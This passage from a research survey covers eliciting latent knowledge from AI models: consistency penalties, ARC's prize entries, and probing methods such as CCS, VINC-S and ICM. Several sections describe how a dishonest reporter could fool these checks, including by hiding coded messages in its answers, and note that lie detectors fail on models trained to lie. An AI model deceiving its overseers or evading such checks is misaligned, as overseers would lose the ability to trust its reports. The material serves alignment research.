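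This comparison depends on how much of the predictor an honest reporter must examine. The direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed instead of rerunning it. If it must examine one in every thousand of the predictor's variables, it examines 10⁹ × N of them, and the cheater's million runs take 1/500 as much computation. If a few variables are enough to locate the diamond, the direct translator takes less computation than the cheater. ARC's argument therefore works only if the predictor's concepts are far from human ones, for example if it represents the room as atoms or fields.

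The intermediate model must also be able to detect the human's mistake. In the tampering example, this requires knowledge of how memory access can lead to tampering, which a slightly better model could plausibly have. But if X mattered only because of physics that nobody understands, a model of size 2N might be no better than a person at detecting its significance. The cheater would then leave the correlation in place and fail the check. The most useful checks would therefore concern human errors that only the full predictor can detect.

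### Separate provers and random questions

The hope that lying consistently takes a lot of computation draws on a result in complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover that may lie. A single prover can work out its most convincing answers in polynomial space, meaning an amount of memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. The verifier therefore can't use it to confirm any claim that is too hard to check in polynomial space. With two provers that can't communicate, the verifier can confirm a much wider class of claims, called MIP. Neither prover sees the other's questions, so their answers have to be consistent whatever those questions were.

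For example, suppose two provers falsely claim that three colours are enough for a map of four countries that all border one another, if neighbours must have different colours. The verifier asks each prover for the colour of one country, chosen at random. The answers must match if both questions are about the same country, and differ otherwise. A single prover who heard both questions could always pass. Separated provers will fail on at least 2 of the 16 possible pairs of questions, whatever scheme they agreed on beforehand, because any colouring with three colours gives two of the countries the same colour. Their chance of passing 50 rounds is at most (7/8)⁵⁰, or about 0.1%.

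*Eliciting latent knowledge* suggests that randomly chosen sets of inputs could put a dishonest reporter in the same position.

Using the same weights to answer every question does not break the analogy with MIP, because MIP provers are free to agree on a strategy in advance, and shared weights are only an agreement of that kind. But the reporter must process only one input at a time. ARC's algorithm ensures this by querying it about each imagined future separately, whereas developers who put all their questions into one conversation would lose the protection.

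The analogy is weaker here because the checks in the SmartVault can establish less. Lying provers can be caught in the map question because no colouring with three colours obeys the rule about neighbours. Separating the provers only forces them to answer from one fixed colouring, which must break that rule somewhere. In the SmartVault, people supply the rules from their own expectations, and a false story can satisfy all of them. A reporter could store that story in its weights and tell it in every run without knowing what the other runs were asked.

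Random selection also does little against the cheating procedure above. The correlation check adds up answers over many futures, so a model using the procedure can pass by giving each answer with the right probability, without matching any particular answer elsewhere. Random selection should be more useful for checks that compare specific pairs, such as two nearly identical situations where only one has a visible flaw in the picture.

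### Cross-examination in debate

Research on AI debate uses the same idea of questioning separate copies. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges which is right. Experiments with human debaters showed that a dishonest debater could exploit ambiguous words. Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, with three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. It lists 2, 3 and 5 if challenged on the first part, or 5 and 7 if challenged on the second. Each list is defensible, but together they count 5 twice.

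Cross-examination lets the honest debater question an earlier copy of its opponent, which hasn't seen how the argument developed and so can't tell which meaning of "between" will be convenient later. If the copy's answer differs from the opponent's current one, the judge sees the contradiction. If the answers agree, the opponent is committed to one meaning, and the honest debater can attack the part of the argument that depends on the other meaning.

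In theory, this extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE (problems solvable in polynomial space) to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. Two separated provers can handle the same class. Another advantage of debate is that training rewards the opponent for finding the revealing question, whereas ARC's scheme needs someone else to find it.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), reported the problem of "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater presents a long, complicated argument containing an error that neither side can find. Cross-examining copies of the debater is unlikely to help, because they don't know where the error is either and can all describe the steps in the same way. An honest debater may also fail cross-examination, since its copies can give different answers to a sufficiently obscure question.

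### When the truth looks inconsistent

ARC's penalty could likewise favour a cheater over an honest reporter. The cheating procedure pushes correlations away from what a human simulator would produce, and nothing stops it from pushing them past zero. Suppose the cheater reports tampering and a successful defence together in 15% of the futures with X, and each alone in 17.25%. The diamond still looks safe 49.5% of the time, but the two events are now positively correlated. If the penalty keeps falling as the correlation rises above zero, this reporter is penalised less than a direct translator whose reports show no correlation.

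Developers could remove the reward by setting the penalty to zero for any positive correlation, but an honest reporter could still be penalised when tampering and defence really do tend to exclude each other. Ideally, direct translation would receive the lowest possible penalty. *Eliciting latent knowledge* says this is hard to arrange because people's models of the world contain systematic errors, and it reports having "very little idea whether this is a dealbreaker".

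In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about predictable errors in a simpler case, where the agent is rewarded when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. They represent training as a causal influence diagram, a graph that links events in the world to an agent's decisions and rewards. They show that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally will repeat those mistakes, even when it knows the correct answer. They call such an agent an evaluation simulator, a generalisation of ARC's human simulator.

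The proof covers rewards for single answers, but the same reasoning applies to rewards for combinations of answers. If people predictably misjudge which combinations are plausible, a reporter can reduce its penalty by producing the ones they rate as plausible. Random errors do less harm because the reporter can't learn to exploit them.

Friedl and colleagues also consider an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Their example is an engineer who labels code as correct or incorrect. An AI trained on accurate labels might learn to recognise correct code, or it might learn to predict the engineer's verdict. These two AIs would give different answers only when the code contains an error too subtle for the engineer to notice. The theorem states that if training doesn't favour any one of the agents that perform optimally on the training cases, it may produce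 the evaluation simulator, which is the AI that predicts the verdict.

A consistency penalty is meant to remove that indifference. The theorem would no longer apply if the simulator received a higher penalty than the honest agent, but it would apply again if the simulator could get the same score by cheating. The abstract claims more broadly that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour can be certain to produce an honest agent, but the theorem requires indifference. The theorem also doesn't establish how likely dishonesty is.

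The theorem also doesn't settle ARC's question about computation. Friedl and colleagues assume that every agent makes the best use of its model of the world, which leaves out the limits on computation that might make lying harder. They also assume that the agent and the developers think in terms of the same variables, so the agent doesn't have to translate its honest answers into the developers' terms.

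### The 2022 prize entries

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited proposals for solving ELK in January and February 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. A proposal could win by overcoming all the counterexamples ARC had listed so far, so a prize didn't mean ARC thought the method worked. Several winning ideas relied on some form of consistency, and ARC described a new counterexample to each.

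Sam Marks proposed that the reporter's answers should change only slightly when the world changes slightly. In one example, a robber makes a series of attempts to steal a diamond, each time putting a screen showing a fake picture in front of the camera. The screen goes up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames and leaves no trace. The direct translator gives almost the same account of the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator reports a theft in the first nine and a safe diamond in the tenth. Christiano's earlier comparison of neighbouring cases lacked a way to recognise a small change inside the AI's model. Marks's proposal suggests finding pairs of situations where the predictor's activations are close and penalising the reporter if its answers are far apart.

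The counterexample is a predictor whose activations don't vary smoothly with the world. For example, it might store its knowledge as sentences, and inserting the word "not" changes a sentence only slightly but greatly changes what it describes. An honest reporter would then have to change its answers abruptly, and a human simulator's answers might vary more smoothly. Training the predictor to use a smoother representation may not help, because the world itself can behave abruptly. A slight difference in a ball's momentum can put it in a very different place a few seconds later. ARC had found no definition of continuity that reliably favoured the honest reporter.

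The largest group of winners suggested rewarding the reporter when its answers helped another AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. They hoped that honest answers would carry the most useful information in the simplest form. But a reporter could hide messages in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions people are unsure about. The answers to twenty such yes-or-no questions could carry 20 bits of any code the two systems shared. Some entrants therefore limited the possible answers and added consistency constraints, so that the reporter could no longer make up each uncertain answer independently.

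The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied that some facts, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, have no bearing on any of the others, so a reporter could encode messages in its answers about them without contradicting itself. Developers can avoid obviously irrelevant questions, but where tampering is possible, the footage always leaves some relevant facts open too. One of these is whether tampering occurred, so the reporter could use its answer to that question as part of the code. ARC conceded that such a code might take too much computation to be practical, and gave prizes to these proposals because defeating them required the extra pessimistic assumption that it would be practical.

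Abram Demski's proposal tests a reporter's answers against hypothetical changes. Developers choose a different answer to one question, such as "no" to whether the diamond is on the pedestal. They find the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that makes the reporter give that answer, rerun the later parts of the predictor's computation, and ask a person whether the reporter's other answers are now plausible. A dishonest reporter could defeat this test by monitoring one small part of the predictor's state as a signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter answers by simulating a person. When someone alters the signal, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded description of the hypothetical change and gives the answers a person would believe if that change were real. Altering the signal is then the smallest change that works, so the developers' search selects it, and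 the answers pass every consistency test.

### Asking why the answers fit

The counterexamples so far involve a reporter whose answers fit together for the wrong reason. *Eliciting latent knowledge* therefore suggests examining why the answers fit together, an approach that ARC was probably the most excited about at the time. For example, people believe that an object usually falls when someone lets go of it, so any consistent reporter's answers about the two events must agree. A direct translator's answers agree because the predictor represents falling objects and the translator exposes that structure, whereas a human simulator's agree because it searches for explanations that a person would find coherent.

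ARC thinks of a reason as a way to verify that the answers are probably consistent. The crudest way is to run the whole system on many inputs and check whether the answers are consistent. A shorter reason might exist if one neuron represented the diamond being in the room after 10 minutes, another represented it being there after 11, and a strong connection linked the two. Developers could train the reporter together with a reason for its consistency, and prefer reasons that are simple or that depend on facts about the predictor. A dishonest reporter would have difficulty meeting these criteria, because the reason for its consistency would often involve its own reasoning about what the checks expect.

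ARC also considers treating the reason as evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that the predictor and the person are describing the same reality, and that the reporter correctly matches the parts of their models. Developers would compare the probability of finding a given reason if H were true with the probability of finding it for a random reporter. If H initially had a probability of one in a million, the reason would have to be more than a million times more likely under H to make H probable. Consistency produced by searching for consistent answers would be little evidence for H, because the search would succeed whether or not H was true.

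ARC admitted that the proposal was vague and that it had no good account of what a reason is. ARC's summary of the prize entries covers about 90% of them, and none of the approaches it describes works by examining reasons for consistency.

### Using the checks anyway

ARC did not consider its counterexample decisive. *Eliciting latent knowledge* calls the argument that cheating would take little computation "very far from watertight", and says some consistency check may well give direct translation a large computational advantage.

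Consistency penalties might help even if honesty isn't the strategy with the lowest overall penalty. If a dishonest reporter translated the predictor's knowledge as a useful step in producing its answers, training would still have created a translator inside it. ARC thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that better versions of its penalties could make a typical bad reporter work this way. It was most optimistic about combining consistency checks with penalties on computation time and on using variables that the predictor computes late.

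Developers would then have to extract the translator. ARC suggests using imitative generalisation, which searches for information that helps a person perform a task instead of training a model to perform it directly. Here, the person would try to score as well as possible under the penalties, with AI assistance. If the helpful information included the translator, the person could use the translator and discard the tricks. The information must be in a form that people can use, which may mean that learning it takes more resources.

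ARC recommended that developers who had to act with little preparation train many reporters with different penalties, data and architectures, and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. Some of the training should use the strongest consistency checks available. ARC had no general method for devising these checks and would have asked highly skilled people to do it case by case. Using many reporters limits the damage from a penalty that accidentally favours human simulators, because a single honest reporter is enough to get the plan rejected.

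Selecting reporters that agree with one another would not reliably pick out honest ones. The Alignment Research Center pointed out, in response to prize entries that proposed this, that agreement helps only if the ensemble already contains direct translators. If training favours human simulators, they will usually be the ones that agree. Rewarding disagreement would not work either, since a reporter trained to be different or alarming might report tampering that never happened.

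ARC thought its practical recommendations might be enough for simple cases of ELK, but would almost certainly fail for large models that had learned to search for ways to achieve a goal. Such a model could recognise which inputs would never appear in training, and answer honestly only on those that might.

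## Can consistency locate what a model believes in its activations?

The Alignment Research Center proposed, in theory, a reporter that would read a model's knowledge from its internal state. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) built a very simple one for real language models and trained it using only a consistency penalty. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), searches a model's activations for something that takes opposite values on a statement and its negation, as truth should. It uses neither correct answers nor the model's outputs.

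The penalty in CCS trains a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. Activation consistency training alters those activations, but CCS leaves the model unchanged, so it can't make the model honest. At best, developers can compare the probe's output with the model's answers. Burns and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by lying. If the agent keeps track of when it is lying, a probe might detect this even though the agent's messages are deliberately misleading.

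### How the probe works

1. Developers turn each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). One of the two is true, but nobody has to say which.
2. They run the model on both texts and record its activations at the last word of each.
3. They average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each of them, then do the same for the "No" texts. Without this step, the most obvious difference between the two halves would be the final word.
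4. They fit the probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and squashes the total into a probability p between 0 and 1.
5. To answer a question, they average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), since both should be the probability that the answer is "yes".

In step 4, training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss over all the pairs. The loss for one pair is

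[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term, the consistency penalty, is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could satisfy it by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises the pair unless at least one probability is close to zero.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
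| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The loss does not depend on which half of a pair is true. If a probe gives 0.9 to "cats are mammals" and 0.2 to its negation, its loss is 0.05, and a probe that swaps the two numbers has the same loss. Swapping them on every pair reverses every answer without changing the loss. Replacing each probability p with 1 − p also reverses the answer, but it changes 0.9 and 0.2 into 0.1 and 0.8 and lowers the loss to 0.02, because the confidence term rewards probabilities near zero but not probabilities near one.

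Burns and colleagues handled the reversal by scoring each probe both ways round and reporting the higher accuracy, which uses one bit of information from the correct answers. They also describe a method that doesn't need this bit. It relies on the fact that reversed answers break the rules for "and" and "or", so it works only if the model can handle compound statements.

### What the probe recovered

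Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets and six language models, all small by later standards. The tasks included judging whether a film review was positive, identifying the topic of a text, choosing the right ending for a story and answering questions about a passage. They compared CCS with each model's own answers, after shifting the threshold so that half the answers went each way, and with a probe trained on the correct labels, intended as an upper bound. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

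| Accuracy (%) | Model's own answers | CCS | Top principal component | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Mean | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

A probe trained without labels scored well above 50%, which was surprising in itself. Its advantage over the model's own answers is less impressive, because most of it comes from T5. Without T5, the average gain is under two points. CCS was also less sensitive to prompt wording: the standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts was 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the model's own answers.

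The column for the top principal component shows results for a simpler method without a consistency penalty. This method takes the difference between the two normalised activations in each pair, finds the direction in which these differences vary most, and sorts the questions by which side of zero they fall on along it. It scores within about a point of CCS. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that truth is a prominent feature of the activations and easy to find, but it also makes it unclear how much the penalty contributes.

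To test whether the probe could disagree with the model, Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd questions and answers before each prompt (one gave 42 as the square root of banana). They hoped the model would keep giving wrong answers while its internal judgements stayed accurate. Most models were barely affected, but UnifiedQA's own accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS, the probe, went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This looks like a probe that finds the truth while the model says something false, but the prefix may have confused the model simply by being unusual. Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that correct answers in the prefix had a similar effect. The result also depends on which activations the probe uses. On activations from the part of UnifiedQA that writes the answer, CCS's accuracy dropped from 81.0% to 73.5%, much as the model's own accuracy did.

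Another test gives better evidence that CCS does more than copy the model's output. Burns and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words and put the label in the middle of the text, so the model's prediction at the last word should have revealed little about the label. That prediction still identified the sentiment of Amazon reviews 71.6% of the time, but CCS did so 93.7% of the time. A CCS probe trained on Amazon reviews also averaged 71.8% accuracy across the other tasks, so it can't have learned only the quirks of one dataset.

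None of these models was trying to deceive anyone, and Burns and colleagues say they knew of no existing way to test CCS on a model that was actively lying. They also point out that CCS can work only if the model is able to judge whether a statement is true and does so while reading it.

### Burns's case for models that know more than people

Beyond improving accuracy by a few points, Burns wanted a method that could work on questions people cannot answer. Human feedback can teach a model to be truthful only about things that people can check. CCS uses no human answers, so it handles these questions the same way as ordinary ones. Success on ordinary questions would therefore be some evidence that CCS works on harder ones, which would not be true of a method that depends on human labels.

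The argument also requires that a very capable model represents whether a statement is true even when people don't know. Burns argues for this by imagining a prompt that contains many extremely hard questions, each with its correct answer. A good text predictor should predict that the next answer will be correct too. To do so, it must work out which answers are correct, so an internal feature that tracks truth would be useful. Nobody could write such a prompt today, but Burns thought it might be enough for a prompt to suggest that its author was a truthful expert with superhuman knowledge.

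Such a model would presumably also represent what a human would say. This is the human simulator again, as a feature in the activations, and it satisfies the negation rule just as well as truth does. Burns expected a model to have only a few such truth-like features. Developers could find one, then search for another that also has a low loss but doesn't correlate with it, and continue until they had found them all. With eight candidates, three more bits of information would be enough to pick the right one.

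Burns also guessed that the models of the time might represent only what a human would say is true. If so, the 2022 experiments could not test the most important part of the argument.

### Any feature can satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, disputed the claim that few features other than truth satisfy the consistency penalty. Their proof works for any property that a question either has or lacks, such as an even number of letters. A probe can give p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities then sum to one and one of them is zero, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible. A probe based on even letter counts would answer "yes" to "Are cats birds?", which has 12 letters, and "no" to "Are lions mammals?", which has 15.

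A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any set of answers, there is another probe that gives exactly those answers and has the same loss. Replacing both of the original probe's probabilities with one minus their value, wherever it disagrees with the chosen answers, produces this new probe. For this proof, Farquhar and colleagues make the lopsided confidence term symmetric by taking the minimum over p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), so the pairs (0.9, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.8) both have a loss of 0.02.

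The theorems are about the numbers a probe outputs. They don't establish that a simple probe could compute those numbers from real activations, or that training would arrive at them. For example, the number of letters in a question may not be readable from the activations. Farquhar and colleagues say that what training finds depends on which features are most prominent, and that the most prominent one might be knowledge, so they ran experiments to check.

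The first experiment used film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Both texts in each contrast pair ended with the same random word, "Banana" for half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. The unsupervised methods classified the reviews well on ordinary prompts, but with the extra words their accuracy dropped to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the CCS probes instead predicted the random word with 100% accuracy. They couldn't have done this by detecting "Shed" alone, because the word was the same in both halves of a pair. They must have responded to "positive" in one way before "Banana" and in the opposite way before "Shed", so the activations must carry that combination. Which feature a CCS probe learned depended only on the random numbers it started from.

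Farquhar and colleagues concede that real datasets don't have random words added to the end of their prompts. In a more realistic version, the prompt introduces Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gives her opinion of the review. They chose her opinion at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly on the review itself. For T5-FLAN-XXL, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the prompt had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a comparable effect.

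These probes may not have tracked an opinion. They may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the final word of the text. Farquhar and colleagues say this explanation fits the results equally well. The prompt also says that everybody copies Alice, so agreeing with her is the natural way for the text to continue. Either way, the probes had detected something other than the sentiment of the review.

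In the next experiment, the prompt didn't contain Alice's answer to the final example, so a probe had no word to match. The prompt showed three worked examples in which Alice sorted texts by topic. She disliked capitalism, so she always gave the wrong answer when the topic was a company. When the final text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave the answer Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly stayed accurate, as did all the methods on T5-FLAN-XXL. This is weaker evidence than the other two experiments, but it comes closest to testing the worry that a probe will report the beliefs of a character the model is simulating.

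Ordinary prompt wording also affected the results. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probes on Chinchilla were more accurate when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally and avoid popular myths. This instruction shouldn't change what the model knows, and there is no principled way to decide which prompt reveals that knowledge.

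Burns and colleagues trained each CCS probe ten times and kept the one with the lowest loss, whereas Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 of their runs. Keeping the lowest-loss probe would help CCS only if the probes that tracked the truth also tended to have the lowest loss, and the theorems give no reason to expect that. A probe trained on correct labels did well in every experiment, so the truth was present in the activations, but the consistency penalty failed to select it.

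Farquhar and colleagues also reject Burns's plan to list all the truth-like features. Representing superstitions and the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. Each set of beliefs could be a separate feature, and each would be roughly consistent. They expect additional logical rules to eliminate distractions such as "Banana" but not these sets of beliefs.

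### What would count as a belief?

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) ask what such a probe is supposed to measure, and doubt whether probes can find a language model's beliefs. They don't rule out that models have beliefs. They think many systems have good reason to track the truth as a means to some other goal, and that whether a language model does so is an empirical question.

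Part of the difficulty is that there is little to check a probe against. The activations themselves have no obvious meaning. A person who keeps buying shares reveals a belief that prices will rise, whatever they say about it, but a language model only produces text. Its reports about itself may be false, and it may write them without consulting its internal state. It may also use anything in a question's context to produce a suitable answer, so no prompt can separate what the model believes from what it writes to suit the context.

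If a model has beliefs, its beliefs about a statement and its negation should at least be consistent. Levinstein and Herrmann tested this on LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta, with probes trained on labelled statements. On scientific facts such as "The earth orbits the sun", the probes were 81% to 83% accurate. On negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", their accuracy was 37% to 41%, worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "doesn't" would have scored about 18%, so these probes were probably responding partly to whether the other words belonged together. Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

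CCS should be less exposed to this fault because it compares a statement with its opposite from the start. But according to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has identified truth. The property "most people would agree with this" also takes opposite values on a statement and its negation, so a probe could be consistent by tracking that property instead of truth. Labels can rule out some of these alternatives, but a probe trained on human labels may learn whatever property people used to assign them.

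### Attempts to repair the method

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the normalisation in step 3, which subtracts the two averages, removes only the most prominent difference within a pair, the one between "Yes" and "No". CCS then relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge. The paper proposes sorting the examples into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. In the random-word experiment, this would mean subtracting one pair of averages from the reviews that end in "Banana" and another from those that end in "Shed", which should remove the distraction. However, the most prominent remaining feature might still not be the model's own belief.

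A more ambitious repair came from a team at EleutherAI, a research group that studies open language models, and elsewhere, who worked on it in spring 2023. Their method, VINC-S, starts from the principal-component method in the table above. They show that this method favours consistency even though its designers put no consistency penalty into it. Suppose a direction in the activations gives scores A to a set of statements and scores B to their negations. The principal-component method looks for the direction with the largest value of

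Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

If A and B each have a variance of 1, this equals 4 when B moves exactly opposite to A, 2 when the two are uncorrelated, and 0 when they move exactly together. So the method tends to select directions in which a high score for a statement goes with a low score for its negation. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and the principal-component method agree more often than independent methods would, and took this as a sign that the consistency penalty in CCS does very little. But the two methods could also agree because both reward negation consistency, CCS explicitly and the principal-component method implicitly. Under either explanation, their experiments with inserted words and opinions count against both methods.

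VINC-S gives separate weights to four things that a good direction should have:

- *Variance*: the scores should differ widely from one proposition to another.
- *Invariance*: all paraphrases of a statement should get nearly the same score.
- *Negative covariance*: a statement and its negation should get opposite scores.
- *Supervision*: where trusted labels exist, true and false statements should have different average scores.

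The invariance term also penalises inconsistency across inputs. It would lower the value of a direction that scored "MSG is safe in normal amounts" high and "People can eat normal amounts of MSG without harm" low. Because all four terms are quadratic in the direction, a standard calculation finds the best direction exactly, whereas CCS searches from a random start and can end up with a different probe each time.

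EleutherAI tested VINC-S on the Quirky Models benchmark, which consists of models fine-tuned on 12 tasks to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt and to answer correctly when "Alice" does. It trained the probes on easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on harder questions in Bob's. A probe that had learned to track the model's output would fail in Bob's contexts, so this test is much closer to the original problem than the datasets Burns and colleagues used.

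The score was the AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over all layers of the models, the best settings of VINC-S reached 0.648. A probe that used only the labels, by taking the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, reached 0.63. The principal-component method reached 0.611. These gaps are small, and 0.648 is the best result from a search over many settings, which tends to inflate the score.

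All the best settings gave no weight to negation consistency, which was even worse for the original idea. Across all layers, that term made results worse, while plain variance, which the team had thought unprincipled, was important. Paraphrase invariance might have helped slightly. EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful". The test may have put every method at a disadvantage, because the probes read the model's activations after a proposed answer had been added to the text, and the fine-tuning had never taught the model to be right or wrong at that position.

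### Truth directions in more capable models

The failure on negations seems to have been partly due to the models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether each of eight models from Meta's Llama family has a single "truth direction", a direction in its activations that separates true statements from false ones however people phrase them. For each of six subjects, including cities, animals and inventors, they trained four kinds of probe on labelled affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same subject.

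With Llama-2-7B, the probes did not carry over to negated statements on any of the six subjects. They did carry over on four subjects with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the larger models, the choice of probe made hardly any difference. Bao and colleagues conclude that Levinstein and Herrmann's negative result came from an inconsistency inside the language model, and that simple probes are good enough when the model represents truth consistently. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low standard.

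Bao and colleagues also tested probes on statements joined by "and" or "or" in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained only on simple statements did better than chance on both, and usually scored higher on "and". This matters for Burns's method of telling the true group from the false one, which works only if the model represents compound statements correctly. As a control, they trained the same probes on a copy of the model with random weights. The AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the original probes had been detecting something the model learned in training.

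These findings show a feature in the activations that follows the logic of truth, which CCS had assumed exists. They don't show that a consistency penalty would find it. All four probes were trained on labels, and Farquhar and colleagues had already seen that labelled probes succeed where CCS fails. People also already know whether the statements used are true, so "true" and "what a well-informed person would say" always received the same label. Burns's question about knowledge that people lack remains untested.

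The division of statements into true and false can be disputed. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) argues that existing probes rest on three flawed assumptions and proposes a probe with more than two classes. A model may have no belief about some statements, but the confidence term in CCS pushes the probe to classify even those as true or false.

The important test for honesty is a model that knows one thing and says another. The post *Did you lie?* reports experiments on 13 model organisms, which are models that researchers trained to lie. The models' written reasoning gave evidence that they believed something other than what they said. Lie detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but every detector that used activations or the probabilities of the model's words became much less accurate when the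 lying came from training. A detector that does well on prompted lies may therefore fail on a model that lies habitually.

Research on eliciting knowledge without labels has also moved away from activations. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, which Burns co-wrote with Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes a later method that searches for a coherent set of labels instead of a direction in the activations.

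Simply asking a model whether its statements are truthful has proved hard to beat. In tests by Anthropic, models classified their own statements as truthful or not with an average AUROC of 0.82, even when researchers had fine-tuned them to lie. The best technique, which asked a model fine-tuned for honesty to judge the statements, reached 0.88. But the models fine-tuned to lie had not been trained to defend their lies coherently in other contexts, such as when someone later asked them to act as a lie detector. A model that lied consistently across contexts would be harder to catch this way.

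## Can a search for coherent labels replace human supervision?

CCS required only that a probe treat a statement and its negation as opposites, and many features other than truth meet that requirement. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stricter one. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels thousands of claims "True" or "False" without human help by searching for the set of labels in which the model can best predict each label from the rest. Developers then fine-tune the model on those labels. Consistency therefore helps to choose the training labels, but ICM doesn't penalise the model's own answers for being inconsistent.

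### The score

Let D be a set of claims x₁, …, x_N with labels y₁, …, y_N. ICM gives it the score

U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other claims and their labels) − I(D)

The sum is called mutual predictability. To compute one term, developers put all the other claims and their labels into the model's prompt as worked examples, then read the probability the model gives to the remaining claim's label. The sum is high when the labels follow a single pattern that the model recognises. I(D) counts contradictions between labels, and α sets the weight of mutual predictability relative to those contradictions.

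Mutual predictability alone has a trivial solution, which is to give every claim the same label. A model that has read a hundred claims marked "True" will predict "True" for the next one. The contradiction count is meant to block this with simple rules. Two solutions to the same maths problem can't both be "True" if their final answers differ, and "response A is better than B" and "response B is better than A" can't both be "True".

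Suppose a shop has three boxes of four pencils and sells two. Solutions 1 and 2 are worded differently, but both correctly conclude that 10 pencils are left. Solutions 3 and 4 add the two pencils instead of subtracting them and conclude that 14 are left. There are 16 ways to label the four solutions "True" or "False". The contradiction rule excludes the nine that mark at least one solution from each pair "True". Of the remaining seven, one is correct, one marks only the two wrong solutions "True", one marks all four "False", and four mark a single solution "True". All seven have a contradiction count of zero, so the choice between them depends on mutual predictability.

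The table shows how it might do so. The probabilities are invented, the logarithms are natural, and α is 50, the value Wen and colleagues start with. Each contradictory pair adds 2 to I(D), because the formula counts it in both orders.

| Labels for solutions 1, 2, 3, 4 | Probability of each label given the other three | Mutual predictability | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, True, False, False | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
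| False, False, True, True | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, False, False, False | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71.3 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.80 | −0.89 | 8 | −52.6 |

The first row can beat the second because the model has learned from its training text how people use the word "True". CCS lacked this advantage, since its loss is the same when a probe reverses every answer. But the preference for the first row therefore comes entirely from the model. If the model had learned to expect "True" next to a popular error, the labels that mark the error as true would win.

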